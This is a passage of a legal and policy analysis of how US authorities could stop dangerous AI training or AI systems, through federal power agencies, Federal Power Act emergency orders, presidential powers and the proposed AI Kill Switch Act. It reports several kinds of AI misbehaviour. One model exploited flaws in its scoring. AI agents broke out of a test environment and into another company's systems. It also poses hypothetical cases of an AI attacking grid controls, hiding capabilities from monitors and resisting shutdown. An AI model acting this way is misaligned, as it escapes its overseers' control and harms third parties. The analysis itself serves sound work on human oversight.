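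Bonneville could cut off a data center without affecting other customers only if a single Bonneville substation fed that site alone. But large loads usually have at least two feeds, and they often connect to lines that the local utility owns. In Umatilla's case, Bonneville might have to open several connections and black out much of the cooperative's territory, including food plants and irrigation pumps. The cooperative could cut the power with less disruption at its own substations, but officials would again need its consent. In either case, Amazon's diesel generators would keep at least some of the servers running.

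Google's data centers in The Dalles, Oregon, present the same problem on a smaller scale, because a local public utility district supplies both them and the town. Officials would have to study each site's circuit diagrams to know whether Bonneville's control of transmission would be useful there.

Aluminum smelters show that Bonneville can bring about large industrial shutdowns when it has prepared for them. Under the 1980 Act, its sales to the smelters had to provide part of the region's power reserves, so Bonneville could interrupt them to protect other customers. During the West Coast power crisis of 2000–01, it went further and paid smelters to stay closed, and most of the region's aluminum production stopped. But the companies agreed to those deals, and some found they could make more money by not using electricity than by making metal. An AI developer racing its competitors would want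 far more money and might refuse any offer.

### The limits on Bonneville

Congress requires Bonneville to offer all utilities, on a fair and nondiscriminatory basis, the transmission capacity it doesn't need for federal power. Cutting transmission to one data center would be hard to reconcile with that duty unless it was done for the safety or reliability of the grid. Bonneville also has power and transmission contracts with local utilities. The current power contracts end in 2028, and the utilities have signed replacements that run to 2044. Carrying out an order to cut power would breach Bonneville's contracts unless one of their terms allowed it.

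Challenges to the Administrator's final decisions go directly to the Ninth Circuit federal appeals court and must be filed within 90 days. The court often defers to Bonneville on business matters but has enforced statutory limits on it. In *Pacific Northwest Generating Cooperative v. Department of Energy* (2009), the court rejected payments that Bonneville had agreed to make to aluminum companies instead of selling them power, partly because the law requires Bonneville to follow sound business principles. Disconnecting a customer that pays its bills would be hard to defend as sound business. The government would need another source of authority, most likely a section 202(c) emergency order. The Secretary's control over Bonneville would then matter mainly because it made Bonneville more certain to comply.

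A local utility could challenge the order in court as Bonneville's customer. Amazon or Google would argue that the order harmed them too, but they might have more trouble with a contract claim, since their contracts are with the local utility. In Memphis, SpaceXAI will have its own agreement with TVA, which makes it easier for officials to order a cut at Colossus 2 but also gives the company a more direct way to challenge the order, by enforcing that agreement.

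### The smaller power agencies

The Energy Department has three other power marketing agencies, each led by an Administrator whom the Secretary appoints. The Western Area Power Administration sells federal hydropower in 15 states and owns more than 17,000 miles of transmission lines. It could have some of Bonneville's physical influence, though in most places its lines carry a smaller share of the power than Bonneville's do. The Southwestern Power Administration has a much smaller network, and the Southeastern Power Administration owns no transmission lines and relies on other companies to deliver its power. All three sell mainly to public utilities and cooperatives, which usually have other suppliers. Santa Clara's city utility, for example, buys some power from Western but would not have to turn off Silicon Valley's data centers if Western stopped selling.

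### How many AI sites are within reach?

Data centers account for about 1,100 to 1,200 megawatts of Umatilla's load and an average of 280 megawatts in Grant County, and MLGW supplies less than 160 megawatts to the Memphis campuses, for a total of about 1.6 gigawatts. All US data centers used 192 terawatt-hours in 2024, an average of about 22 gigawatts, so these three areas account for roughly 7% of the electricity used by US data centers.

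That figure could be too high or too low. National demand has grown since 2024, which lowers the percentage. The sum leaves out The Dalles and other sites in both regions, including Google data centers that TVA will help supply with nuclear power from 2030, according to Energy Connects' *TVA to Buy Advanced Nuclear Power for Google Data Centers*. The sum also counts ordinary cloud computing as well as AI.

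Among the best-known AI campuses, the share inside the two agencies' territories is somewhat higher, at two of eight. Both are in Memphis, in TVA's territory. The six outside are OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, Amazon's campus for Anthropic in Indiana, Microsoft's in Wisconsin and Georgia, and Meta's in Ohio and Louisiana. Eight famous sites are hardly a fair sample, though, and both Memphis sites belong to one company that makes most of its own power.

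It seems reasonable to estimate that 5% to 20% of major AI sites get a meaningful part of their electricity through TVA or Bonneville. The agencies could disconnect fewer than that without a local utility's help. Those sites would include Colossus 2 once its connection is live, any other data center that buys directly from TVA, and any in the Northwest served by its own Bonneville line. If the officials' list had sites in Memphis, northern Virginia and Abilene, federal ownership would help them only in Memphis, where SpaceXAI's turbines would still be running.

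## Which federal emergency powers cross these boundaries?

Two sections of the Federal Power Act let the Energy Secretary give emergency orders across most of the boundaries between utilities, but both exist to protect the electricity supply. Section 202(c) covers orders to generate, deliver or transmit power. In 2026 the Department of Energy used it to let grid operators move data centers onto their backup generators. Section 215A covers a broader set of measures once the President has identified a threat to the grid. It would probably apply to an AI system that was breaking into power plants, but it would not apply to a dangerous training run that left the grid unharmed. A federal appeals court has recently read section 202(c) too narrowly to cover such a run either.

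| | Section 202(c) | Section 215A |
|---|---|---|
| Who finds the emergency | Energy Secretary | President, in writing |
| What counts | War, or an emergency arising from high demand, shortages "or other causes" | An attack on the grid or a severe solar storm, or the imminent danger of one |
| What the Secretary can order | Connections, generation, delivery, interchange and transmission | "Emergency measures" to protect or restore reliability |
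| Who can receive an order | The text has no list | The national reliability organization, its regional bodies, and owners, users and operators of critical electric infrastructure |
| Time limit | 90 days, renewable, if the order may conflict with environmental law; otherwise none stated | 15 days, renewable |

### Can the Secretary forbid a delivery?

Congress wrote the main language of section 202(c) in 1935 and has not changed it since, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Power Act* (2026). The Secretary can act without a request, notice or a hearing, so orders can come quickly. ERCOT asked for one on January 24, 2026, before a winter storm, and received it the same day. In July the Southwest Power Pool (SPP), which runs the grid in much of the Great Plains, requested one verbally.

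Under the U.S. Code, the Secretary may "require by order" the generation, delivery, interchange or transmission of electricity that "will best meet the emergency and serve the public interest." The section does not mention stopping a delivery, which a power cut would require.

The government could argue that the authority to direct electricity to some customers includes the authority to withhold it from others. If a line can carry only 300 megawatts and the Secretary orders all of it delivered to a city, a data center on the same line gets nothing. A paragraph Congress added in 2015 gives this reading a little more support. It protects companies from environmental penalties for any "omission or action" an order makes necessary, so Congress apparently expected some orders to require a company not to do something. The Congressional Research Service also describes the authority as covering almost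 any temporary change to how the electricity system operates.

But the omission that Congress had in mind could be a failure to run pollution controls, and the department's past orders give the government little support. The Congressional Research Service counts 39 events that led to orders between 2000 and October 1, 2026, 23 of them weather-related. Until 2025, every order either told power plants to run as needed or connected the main Texas grid to its neighbors. Orders since then have kept old plants open, put backup generators to use and, in Puerto Rico, made the utility clear vegetation around power lines. The department has not tested an order for a power plant to reduce its output. To stop an AI data center that has its own turbines, the Secretary would have to forbid both the delivery of grid power and the generation of power on site, and neither has a precedent.

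An order that diverted power from a data center to homes during a real shortage would be fairly easy to defend, but the text gives much weaker support for a ban on delivery when the grid has power to spare.

### Could "other causes" include a dangerous AI?

The Secretary might argue that a training run was an emergency arising from "other causes." That argument became much harder to make on September 11, 2026, when an appeals court in Washington, D.C., threw out an order to keep a coal plant open.

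Consumers Energy, a private utility, had planned for years to close its J.H. Campbell plant in Michigan. State regulators and the regional grid operator approved the closure after finding that new sources would more than replace the lost power, according to the D.C. Circuit in *People of the State of Michigan v. United States Department of Energy* (2026). In May 2025, shortly before the closure date, Energy Secretary Chris Wright ordered the plant to stay available. The administration told the judges that it alone could decide whether an energy emergency existed, Inside Climate News reported.

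All three judges disagreed with the Department of Energy (DOE), Gearino, Gopal and Lavelle (2026) report in *Court Rules Against Trump Order to Keep Costly Michigan Coal Plant Running*. The court adopted a test, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, that requires "a grid-reliability risk that calls for an immediate response by DOE in particular." Howland (2026) reports in *Court rejects DOE ‘emergency’ order delaying coal plant retirement as overstep* that the court said the department's broader reading would invite "frequent federal interventions" without support in the statute.

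A dangerous training run could well call for an immediate response, but it would not usually put the grid at risk. One exception is a run whose power use swings sharply enough to disturb the voltage nearby, but the obvious remedy would be to smooth out the swings, and the training could then continue. The department's regulations, which date from 1981, don't help either, because they describe an emergency as an unexpected inadequate supply of electricity.

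The ruling may not last. A coalition of states led by West Virginia has asked the full court to reconsider it, arguing that the panel limited the department's powers "at a hard moment for the grid," according to Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Revisit DOE Coal Plant Order Ruling*. Other challenges to coal plant orders are still open, and another appeals court could disagree with the panel. Even if one does, the Act lets a challenger choose between the D.C. Circuit and the circuit where the affected utility is located, so a data center company could take its case to the court that reads the department's powers more narrowly.

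Inventing a shortage would be as risky for the Secretary as for ERCOT. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court blocked a citizenship question on the census because the government's stated reason was contrived.

The section's wartime clause is more promising. While the United States is at war, the Secretary does not have to find a shortage or any other cause before acting, and the Michigan case did not concern that clause. One compilation cited by the Congressional Research Service lists 29 uses of the section before 2000, 22 of them connected with the Second World War. Even in wartime, the Secretary would still have to explain how the power to require delivery of electricity includes the power to prevent it.

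Even a legally weak order might last long enough to work. The D.C. Circuit ruled almost 16 months after the first Campbell order, by which time the department had renewed it several times. Asking for a rehearing or going to court does not automatically suspend an order under the Act. A developer would therefore need an emergency stay from a court, and would probably ask for one within hours. Officials would have a more immediate problem if the utility delayed. Its lawyers would have read the Michigan decision and might advise it to wait for a judge to rule.

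### Does section 202(c) bind Texas and the exempt utilities?

In practice, the Department of Energy uses section 202(c) inside ERCOT as it does elsewhere. The Congressional Research Service's list names Texas in seven of its 39 events, going back to Hurricanes Katrina and Rita in 2005. The section's text supports this practice because it does not mention interstate commerce. The department's *Order No. 202-26-01*, from January 2026, directs ERCOT and owners of backup generation in its region to comply. But ERCOT had requested that order, so Texas had no reason to fight it, and an order that Texas opposed would be a much better test of the department's authority.

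It is less clear whether section 202(c) applies to city utilities, public utility districts and exempt cooperatives. Section 201(f) exempts them, and Congress's list of provisions that apply anyway includes section 215A but not section 202(c). Section 202(d) lets utilities outside FERC's jurisdiction make temporary connections in an emergency without becoming subject to it, which suggests that Congress expected exempt utilities to volunteer.

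The Department of Energy has acted as though it can compel public and cooperative utilities. On June 26, 2026, it ordered the five owners of a coal unit in Craig, Colorado, to keep the unit available until late September, according to its *Federal Power Act Section 202(c)* (2026). Two of the owners are public bodies: Platte River Power Authority, which is owned by four Colorado cities, and Salt River Project, a political subdivision of Arizona. A third, Tri-State, is a cooperative, though FERC has regulated its rates since 2019.

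This is evidence of the department's view, but it doesn't prove that the view is right. Unlike a private utility, Santa Clara or Grant PUD could answer a section 202(c) order with a respectable argument that the section doesn't apply to them.

### What the department ordered for data centers in 2026

Wright's January letter to grid operators about backup generators also promised emergency orders to support running them. He said the country had 35 gigawatts of unused backup capacity, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Calls on Data Centers to Prepare Backup Power Ahead of Storm* (2026). The department issued such orders to seven grid operators and utilities in January and February, and seven more orders during the summer, according to the Congressional Research Service.

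These are the main ones through July:

| Who received the authority | When it applied in 2026 | Did they use it? |
|---|---|---|
| ERCOT | January 24–27 | Unclear |
| PJM | January 26–31 | No |
| Three municipal power bodies in Florida | February | Apparently yes |
| PJM | May 18–20 | No |
| PJM | June 30–July 7, under two orders | No, but it came close on July 2 |
| PJM | From July 14 | No, as of late July |
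| SPP | July 20–21 | No |
| SPP | July 26–August 3 | No, as of late July |

The Department of Energy also issued a winter order, *Order No. 202-26-07*, to Duke Energy, a private utility that runs its own grid in the Carolinas.

The January order for PJM is typical. The Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-06* authorized PJM, working with its transmission owners, to "direct backup generation resources at data centers" and other large industrial and commercial sites to operate. It counted batteries as backup generation. PJM could use the authority only as a last resort, just before or during a level 3 Energy Emergency Alert. That is the highest alert, when an operator is cutting off ordinary customers or is about to. The order excluded backup equipment that served critical needs at places such as hospitals, water plants, 911 call centers and defense sites, so a data center that did military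 work might have qualified for an exemption.

The wording changed over the year. PJM's request in May was more direct than the January order. PJM wanted to make data centers "rely on power generated by those facilities rather than grid power," as the Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-23* (2026) quotes it. The department granted the request but again worded its instruction as a requirement to run the backup equipment. The data centers would then have stopped drawing from the grid, but the department did not tell anyone to stop delivering power to them. By July, the operative paragraph no longer mentioned data centers. The department's *PJM Interconnection, L.L.C. Order No. 202-26-33A Regarding Backup Generation Resources* (2026) and *Southwest Power Pool, Inc. Order No. 202-26-37* (2026) covered backup generation in general, with the same exemptions for critical sites.

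PJM and SPP both said in July that they had not used the authority, according to Hoplamazian's *Power grids can't handle AI boom as summer heat triggers emergency orders*. During record demand in early July, PJM warned data centers to be ready to switch to backup generation within 15 minutes, but it never told them to switch. SPP reached alert level 3 on July 20, according to the Department of Energy's *DOE Order No. 202-26-36* (2026), but did not use the authority then either. Florida is the likely exception, as the American Public Power Association reports that backup generation ran there in February under three emergency orders. The Congressional Research Service says the extent of use is unclear.

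### How far these orders help

The orders cross the boundary that stopped PJM's plan in October. Before FERC ruled, the Secretary had authorized PJM, for a few days at a time, to give instructions about retail customers' equipment. He addressed the orders to the backup generators as well as to PJM, and from May he let PJM call on local distribution companies, which FERC does not normally regulate. State commissioners received copies, but the orders did not need their approval.

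The orders also show that the communications work. PJM was able to warn large customers across its region, and ERCOT planned to contact backup generator owners itself, according to ERCOT's *January 24 and 25, 2026, DOE 202(c) Orders* (2026). Officials could use the same contacts in a halt.

But a data center that followed one of these orders would keep computing on its backup generators. The department also made those generators easier to run. The order for ERCOT let them exceed federal pollution permits, and the July order for SPP kept their emissions from counting toward certain longer-term limits. Data centers can leave the grid readily. In Virginia in July, a group of them abruptly switched to backup power and took about 3% of electric demand off the system, Hoplamazian reports.

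The grid operators had also asked for the authority, and the data centers had little reason to resist running on generators for a few hours if it helped prevent a blackout. Ari Peskoe, who directs the Electricity Law Initiative at Harvard, told Hoplamazian that the orders were "probably a win-win." An order to stop a training run would face determined opposition and would probably need to last longer than a heat wave.

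Congress may narrow section 202(c) further. A Senate bill would let the department delay a plant's retirement only if the grid operator requested it and nothing else could meet the emergency. A House bill would limit the section to emergencies that are already under way or will occur within six months, and would end every order after 90 days. Both bills expire in January 2027 unless Congress passes them first.

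### Section 215A and attacks on the grid

Congress added section 215A in 2015 to deal with cyberattacks, physical attacks, solar storms and electromagnetic pulses (bursts of energy that can destroy electronics). It solves several problems with section 202(c).

First, it applies more widely. The U.S. Code lets the Secretary give orders to "any owner, user, or operator" of critical electric infrastructure, meaning parts of the high-voltage grid whose loss would harm national security, the economy, or public health or safety. City utilities and cooperatives are not exempt. The word "user" could also include an AI campus that takes power directly from the transmission system. If so, the Secretary could order the company to shut down its own generators and servers, but only if this was necessary to protect the grid.

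A data center on local distribution lines would be harder to reach, because those lines are not part of the high-voltage grid. The section's separate category for infrastructure that serves critical defense facilities might offer a way around this. It covers "any electric infrastructure" outside the facility's control, apparently including local lines. The Secretary could designate an AI data center as such a facility if it was critical to national defense and vulnerable to losing its outside power. That would be an odd use of the category, because Congress created it to keep those facilities supplied.

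The Secretary can also order "emergency measures," a phrase broad enough to include opening a breaker. The government may give a utility's key staff temporary access to classified information about the threat, which could help convince a manager who would otherwise have to take a phoned warning on trust. A company that follows an order is not liable for any resulting violation of the Federal Power Act or environmental rules, unless it is grossly negligent.

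The conditions are stricter than for section 202(c). The President must first identify a "grid security emergency" in a written directive or determination and promptly notify the relevant committees of Congress. For a cyberattack, the definition requires both a malicious electronic act that could disrupt the devices or networks that keep the grid reliable and a disruption that significantly harms reliability. An imminent danger of both is enough, so the President doesn't have to wait for a blackout.

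Suppose an AI system running at the Virginia and Texas sites has broken into the control systems of several power plants. The attack easily fits the definition if a person directed it. If the system acted on its own, the company's lawyers might argue that software cannot be "malicious," a word the section does not define. A court would probably reject that argument while power plants were failing. Disconnecting the data centers running the system would be a sensible way to protect the grid. One determination could support orders for every site on the list, whoever supplied its power.

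Suppose the same company is training a model that experts believe could help terrorists build a biological weapon. Section 215A would not apply, however strong the evidence of danger, because the grid is not under attack or about to be. It also would not cover an AI system that had broken into banks or hospitals but not power companies. The hardest case would be a model that had shown in tests that it could break into grid equipment but had not tried to do so outside those tests. The President could call that an imminent danger, but officials would need evidence that the model was likely to use this ability.

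An order expires after 15 days. The Secretary can reissue it for another 15 days as often as necessary, but each time the President must state in writing that the emergency continues or that the measure is still required. A halt lasting months would need a new statement about twice a month. If the original attack had ended, the link to grid security would look weaker with each renewal.

Congress gave the department 180 days to write procedures for the quick use of this power. The Department of Energy (2018) published them more than a year and a half late, and they remain in force as the Code of Federal Regulations' *Internal Procedures for Issuance of a Grid Security Emergency Order* (2018). No President appears to have declared a grid security emergency. The section gives no special route for challenging an order, so a challenge would presumably go to a federal appeals court, as challenges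 to section 202(c) orders do.

### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 has a broader purpose than either section. Title I lets the President give national defense orders priority over other business and "allocate materials, services, and facilities" to promote the national defense. The Act defines national defense to include protecting critical infrastructure. In January 2001 the Clinton administration used the Act to make suppliers keep selling natural gas to a California utility that was close to bankruptcy.

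The Energy Department's regulations under the Act allow directives that require a person to take certain actions "or refrain from taking" them, whereas section 202(c) includes no power to forbid an action. The Act also defines "person" to include state and local governments and protects anyone who complies from lawsuits for damages. The government could try to use it to allocate electricity away from a data center, whether the supplier was a private company or a city.

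That would still be a stretch. Congress meant the Act to get supplies to the military and other defense programs, and cutting off a company's electricity to stop its research would serve a different aim. The Act also restricts the President's power to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market. A single disconnection might not count as such control, but many could. Most of the Act also expires unless Congress renews it, so officials would have to check that Title I was in force.

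### Orders to private companies, states and cities

If a federal statute did authorize a power cut, the Constitution would still limit who could receive the order. The federal government can regulate a private utility or a cooperative directly, and its valid order overrides any state rule that requires the utility to keep serving the customer. But the federal government generally can't make a state commission issue the order.

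The main electricity case on this point is *FERC v. Mississippi* (1982). A 1978 law required state commissions to carry out federal rules that helped small power producers. It also required them to hold hearings on several federal proposals, such as charging more for electricity at busy times, but not necessarily adopt them. The Supreme Court upheld the law by five votes to four. The majority reasoned that Congress could have taken over the regulation of private utilities completely, so it could let states continue regulating on the condition that they consider its proposals.

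Fifteen years later, the Court set a stricter limit in *Printz v. United States*. Congress had required local law enforcement officers to run background checks on handgun buyers until a federal system was ready. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote for a five-to-four majority that the federal government may not command the officers of a state, or of its cities and counties, to carry out a federal program. The Court applied this rule even though the burden on the officers was small and temporary. A short emergency order to the Virginia commission would probably fail for the same reason.

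*Murphy v. NCAA* (2018) closed off a possible way around *Printz*. Congress had forbidden states to legalize sports betting, and the government argued that this was different from ordering states to do something. The Court held that Congress could not give a state legislature either kind of order. Federal officials therefore couldn't get around *Printz* by prohibiting a commission from "authorizing" electricity service to a data center, and would have to direct their order to the utility itself.

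City utilities are a harder case, because the city is part of its state's government but also sells electricity as a business. Santa Clara could cite *Printz* and argue that the federal government was using city staff to carry out federal AI policy. The federal government would reply that it was regulating the city as a power company. In *Garcia v. San Antonio Metropolitan Transit Authority* (1985), the Supreme Court applied federal wage law to a city's transit system, and in *Murphy* it confirmed that the rule against commandeering does not apply when Congress treats states and private companies alike in an activity both engage in. City utilities already follow federal reliability standards on this basis.

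The federal government's legal position would be strongest if it gave the same order to every supplier on the list, public or private, and told the city's utility only to open a breaker. An order for the city council to pass an ordinance would almost certainly fail. An order aimed at a single city might also fail, because it would look less like a general rule for power companies.

ERCOT's legal status is similarly ambiguous. It is a non-profit corporation, but the Texas Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that it shares the state's immunity from lawsuits because it performs a governmental function. If Texas opposed a halt, it could argue that ERCOT was a state body that federal officials could not command. Near Dallas, federal officials could avoid that dispute by sending the order directly to Oncor, the private company that owns the wires there.

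### Acting without a statute

If none of these laws fit, a President might order the power cut anyway, as Commander in Chief. The closest precedent is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). During the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, arguing that the army could not do without steel. The Supreme Court ruled against him six to three because neither the Constitution nor any act of Congress gave him that power. Five years earlier, Congress had considered letting the government seize businesses in labor disputes and had decided against it.

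Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion has become the usual guide in such cases. In his view, a President's power is greatest when Congress has authorized the action and weakest when the action conflicts with what Congress wants. A "zone of twilight" lies between the two, where Congress has been silent. The government would argue that cutting power to a dangerous training run falls in that zone, since Congress has passed no law on cutting power to AI systems. The developer would answer that Congress has passed at least two laws on electricity emergencies and tied the powers in both to the grid. The developer has the better argument if the danger is only expected. If an AI system were already attacking the country, the President could rely on the long-recognized power to respond to a sudden attack, and judges would be much less willing to interfere.

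The steel case also shows that a President can keep control of seized property for weeks before the Supreme Court rules. Truman seized the mills on April 8, and the government controlled them until the Court ruled on June 2, apart from a brief interruption after a lower court ruled against him. But Truman took only legal control of the mills and left the companies' managers to run them. To cut a data center's power, a President would need a utility's crew to open the breaker, or federal officers who knew which one to open.

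## Could an order to AI companies, or a new law, avoid the problem?

Ordering an AI company to shut down its system would usually be faster than ordering utilities to cut its electricity. In June 2026, one letter from the Commerce Department led Anthropic to withdraw two of its most capable models from every customer the same day. A bill in Congress, the AI Kill Switch Act, would give the government a standing power to issue shutdown orders, though it might not cover a training run before the model's release. Officials might still need to cut the electricity if a company refused to stop, lost control of its system or could not prove that it had stopped. Congress could make that easier by passing one law for all electricity suppliers, but dividing authority also has some advantages.

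### Why not just order the company to stop?

Only a few companies develop the most advanced AI in the United States. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) names six companies whose executives signed voluntary safety commitments with President Trump in September 2026: Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia. Even counting developers not on that list, there are probably fewer leading AI developers than utilities that supply their data centers.

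Suppose the officials' list has three sites, all running one company's model. Officials could send that company a single order, instead of separate orders to a private utility in Virginia, a wires company in Texas and a rural cooperative. The order could cover the generators at each site, and perhaps any data centers the company uses abroad. The company's engineers could also stop only the dangerous work, whereas a utility would have to cut off the whole site.

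Developers know how to stop training. Perez cites Anthropic's disclosure in August 2026 that it had rolled back one model's training in February after finding that the model was exploiting flaws in its scoring. Anthropic made that decision itself, but complying with an order would take much the same engineering.

An order to an AI company would not depend on a state commission or a city council, but the government would still need a law authorizing it. Like a power cut, the order would do little once other people had copies of the model's files.

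### The June 2026 directive

Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9, 2026. Claude Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, was available only to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure companies. On June 12, the US government ordered Anthropic by letter to suspend all foreign nationals' access to both models, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees.

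A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department sent the letter, which Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) calls unprecedented. Anthropic cut off everyone because it "had no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time," according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). According to an Axios headline that Perez cites, the company had 90 minutes to take down Fable.

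The letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way, found by Amazon researchers, to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic trained a filter to block that method, the department lifted its controls, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again on July 1.

The episode is good evidence that a federal order can take a widely used AI system out of service within hours. It is weaker evidence about a halt, because the letter only restricted access to two finished models. It did not require Anthropic to stop training or switch off any chips, and the company's other models stayed available. Anthropic also chose to comply while objecting publicly, so the episode is little evidence of how long a determined company could resist.

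It also left the legal question open. Perez reports that the government has not published the directive or stated its legal basis. An executive order on AI from a week earlier did not supply one, since it set up only voluntary arrangements for reviewing new models. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the directive as an escalation in the use of export controls to keep advanced AI from foreign nationals. Controls with that purpose are poorly suited to stopping a training run that has no outside users. The government could bar the developer's foreign employees from the project, which might slow it considerably, but the American staff could keep the chips running.

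Later that month, OpenAI delayed the release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request, under protest. According to Perez, the government's influence in this case came from voluntary agreements. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts."

### What the AI Kill Switch Act would do

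On July 23, 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill that would create such a process. The table follows the sponsor's July 13 draft of the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which became H.R. 9917.

| Question | Under the bill |
|---|---|
| Who gives the order? | The Secretary of Homeland Security, through the director of the federal cybersecurity agency, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence |
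| Which systems? | AI systems developed with more than $100 million of computing, at US cloud prices |
| Which companies? | Those that operate such a system, offer it to others and, with their affiliates, earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year |
| What triggers an order? | A finding that a "covered incident" has occurred |
| What are the penalties? | Up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions |
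| How can the company object? | It can ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours and petition the D.C. Circuit within 60 days |

Covered incidents include interference with a lawful shutdown instruction, the AI hiding a capability, intention or action from a monitoring system, and unintended conduct by the AI that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. The broadest category is a "loss-of-control scenario," in which the AI pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend. Read literally, that definition could include fairly minor misbehavior, although the order would have to be proportionate to the incident.

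The Secretary could order a company to stop running the model for users, suspend particular accounts or shut the system down. The company would have to act as soon as practicable, preserve the model's files and operating data, and confirm that it had complied. Homeland Security would verify this through an audit, an inspection or a similar review. A request for reconsideration would not suspend the order, and would fail if the Secretary did not answer within five days.

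Homeland Security could impose penalties only after notice and a hearing. That is too slow to stop a training run overnight, though the threat of penalties might persuade a company to comply. A company that had earned $500 million from its system could lose all of it after defying the order for 25 days. The Secretary could also refer the case to the Attorney General, who could ask a federal court to enforce the order.

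The orders would go to AI companies, and the bill does not mention electricity. A cloud company that ran the model and sold access to it might qualify as a covered company, but a landlord that only rented out the building would not, and neither would a utility.

### Would it cover a training run before release?

The revenue test would exclude a start-up that had raised billions of dollars to train its first model but had no income from it. The bill would also not cover a company that used its AI only internally, because it would not be offering the system to anyone else.

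It is harder to tell whether the bill covers an established company's new model. If the company must have earned $500 million from that particular model, no new model can pass the test in the year of its release. If revenue from earlier models is enough, the bill covers the company, and its unreleased model might count as a covered system once training had used $100 million of computing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) takes the narrower view that covered systems are those offered to third parties. The Secretary would update both definitions by rule, and could perhaps settle the question that way.

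The bill also leaves it unclear whether an order could stop training. The draft mentions stopping "inference," or running a trained model to produce outputs. Its general power to "shut down such technology" might include training, but a company could dispute that. California's S.B. 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, was clearer. Perez notes that its shutdown requirement expressly included the training run and, in some circumstances, also applied to operators of computing clusters.

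The incident test is a bigger obstacle. The draft bill requires the Secretary to determine that an incident "has occurred," so experts' fear of what a model might do after training would not be enough. The bill mentions a "credible risk" of an incident only in the part about which shutdown capabilities companies might have to maintain.

Even a serious incident might not count under the bill if it began in a test, because the bill excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing." Two days before Lieu and Moran introduced the bill, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken out of an internal cybersecurity evaluation and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Broadband Breakfast points out that the breach began inside a test and involved an unreleased model. Homeland Security could answer that the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in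 a controlled environment, which the agents had left. But the bill does not define "other structured testing," so a company could still argue that the exclusion applies.

### The bill's prospects

At the end of November 2026, H.R. 9917 was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. It will expire in early January 2027 unless it becomes law first. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before then, and he has been better placed to push for that since November 18, when House Democrats elected him caucus chair, their fourth-highest post in the chamber.

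If the bill expires, Lieu could reintroduce it in a Congress with Democratic majorities in both chambers, but President Trump could still veto it. *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026) reports that before the midterm elections he said he would become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost their majority. However, Giella considers AI one of the few areas with bipartisan support.

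A similar bill has already failed to advance in the Senate. On September 16, Republican Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana tried to advance his AI Emergency Button Act, which would require developers to build in a way for humans to shut their systems down. According to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), he asked for unanimous consent, so one senator's objection was enough to stop him. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected because he wanted Congress to hear from the industry and debate the regulations first. Kennedy said there was "no appetite" for AI regulation among Senate Republicans, according to Fox News' *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’* (2026).

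Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates thinks kill switches are the wrong priority. He told NBC News that AI systems cannot yet "autonomously grab computers" and resist being shut down, and he would prefer mandatory monitoring, according to Giella. The July breach only partly contradicts him, because OpenAI's agents did get into another company's computers but that company was able to stop them.

### When would electricity still matter?

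The German broadcaster DW points out that even with the AI Kill Switch Act in force, the government would rely on profit-driven companies to cooperate.

If a company refused to stop, officials could seek a court order or send federal agents to the site before calling its utility. If a different company operates the data center, they could also have that company's staff shut down the servers and generators. Cutting the grid supply makes sense when the people inside the building will not help, or when officials can't reach them in time.

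The company might also lose control of its system. Perez reports that about 1,200 agents took part in the July breach and 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. During those four days, officials would not have known which company to order to stop or which data center to disconnect.

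If the engineers know what is happening but their software commands fail, they can usually go to the electrical room and turn off the equipment by hand. A breaker outside the site would be more useful if they could not get in, or if the AI had taken over the building's own electrical controls. These cases are narrow, but a legal order to the company would achieve nothing in them.

Perez has some broader evidence that companies may lack the means to stop their systems. He examined 1,213 reported incidents of harm involving AI since 2003 and found that something stopped the system in only 241. A built-in technical cutoff did so in 32 of those, and a platform or cloud provider in 34. Where a stop was possible but missing, the usual gap was legal authority, but for physical harms and AI agents it was more often the technical ability to stop. Two AI models made the initial judgments and agreed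 only about 60% of the time on whether a stop had been feasible. The incidents also include deepfakes and flawed court algorithms, so they are only a rough guide to an emergency at a large data center.

Verifying that the company has stopped is a separate problem. A utility could help by providing meter readings, which is a much smaller step than cutting the power. If a campus that normally draws 500 megawatts falls to 20, most of its grid-powered computing has probably stopped. The meter would not show what the remaining chips were doing, and inspectors would have to check any on-site generators.

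Perez warns that an abrupt power cut may also corrupt the logs investigators need to work out what happened. It would not undo anything the AI had already done elsewhere, such as sending messages or changing records. An orderly shutdown avoids the risk to the logs, so the company's own engineers should do the shutdown if the company is willing to cooperate.

### Perez's proposal for emergency orders

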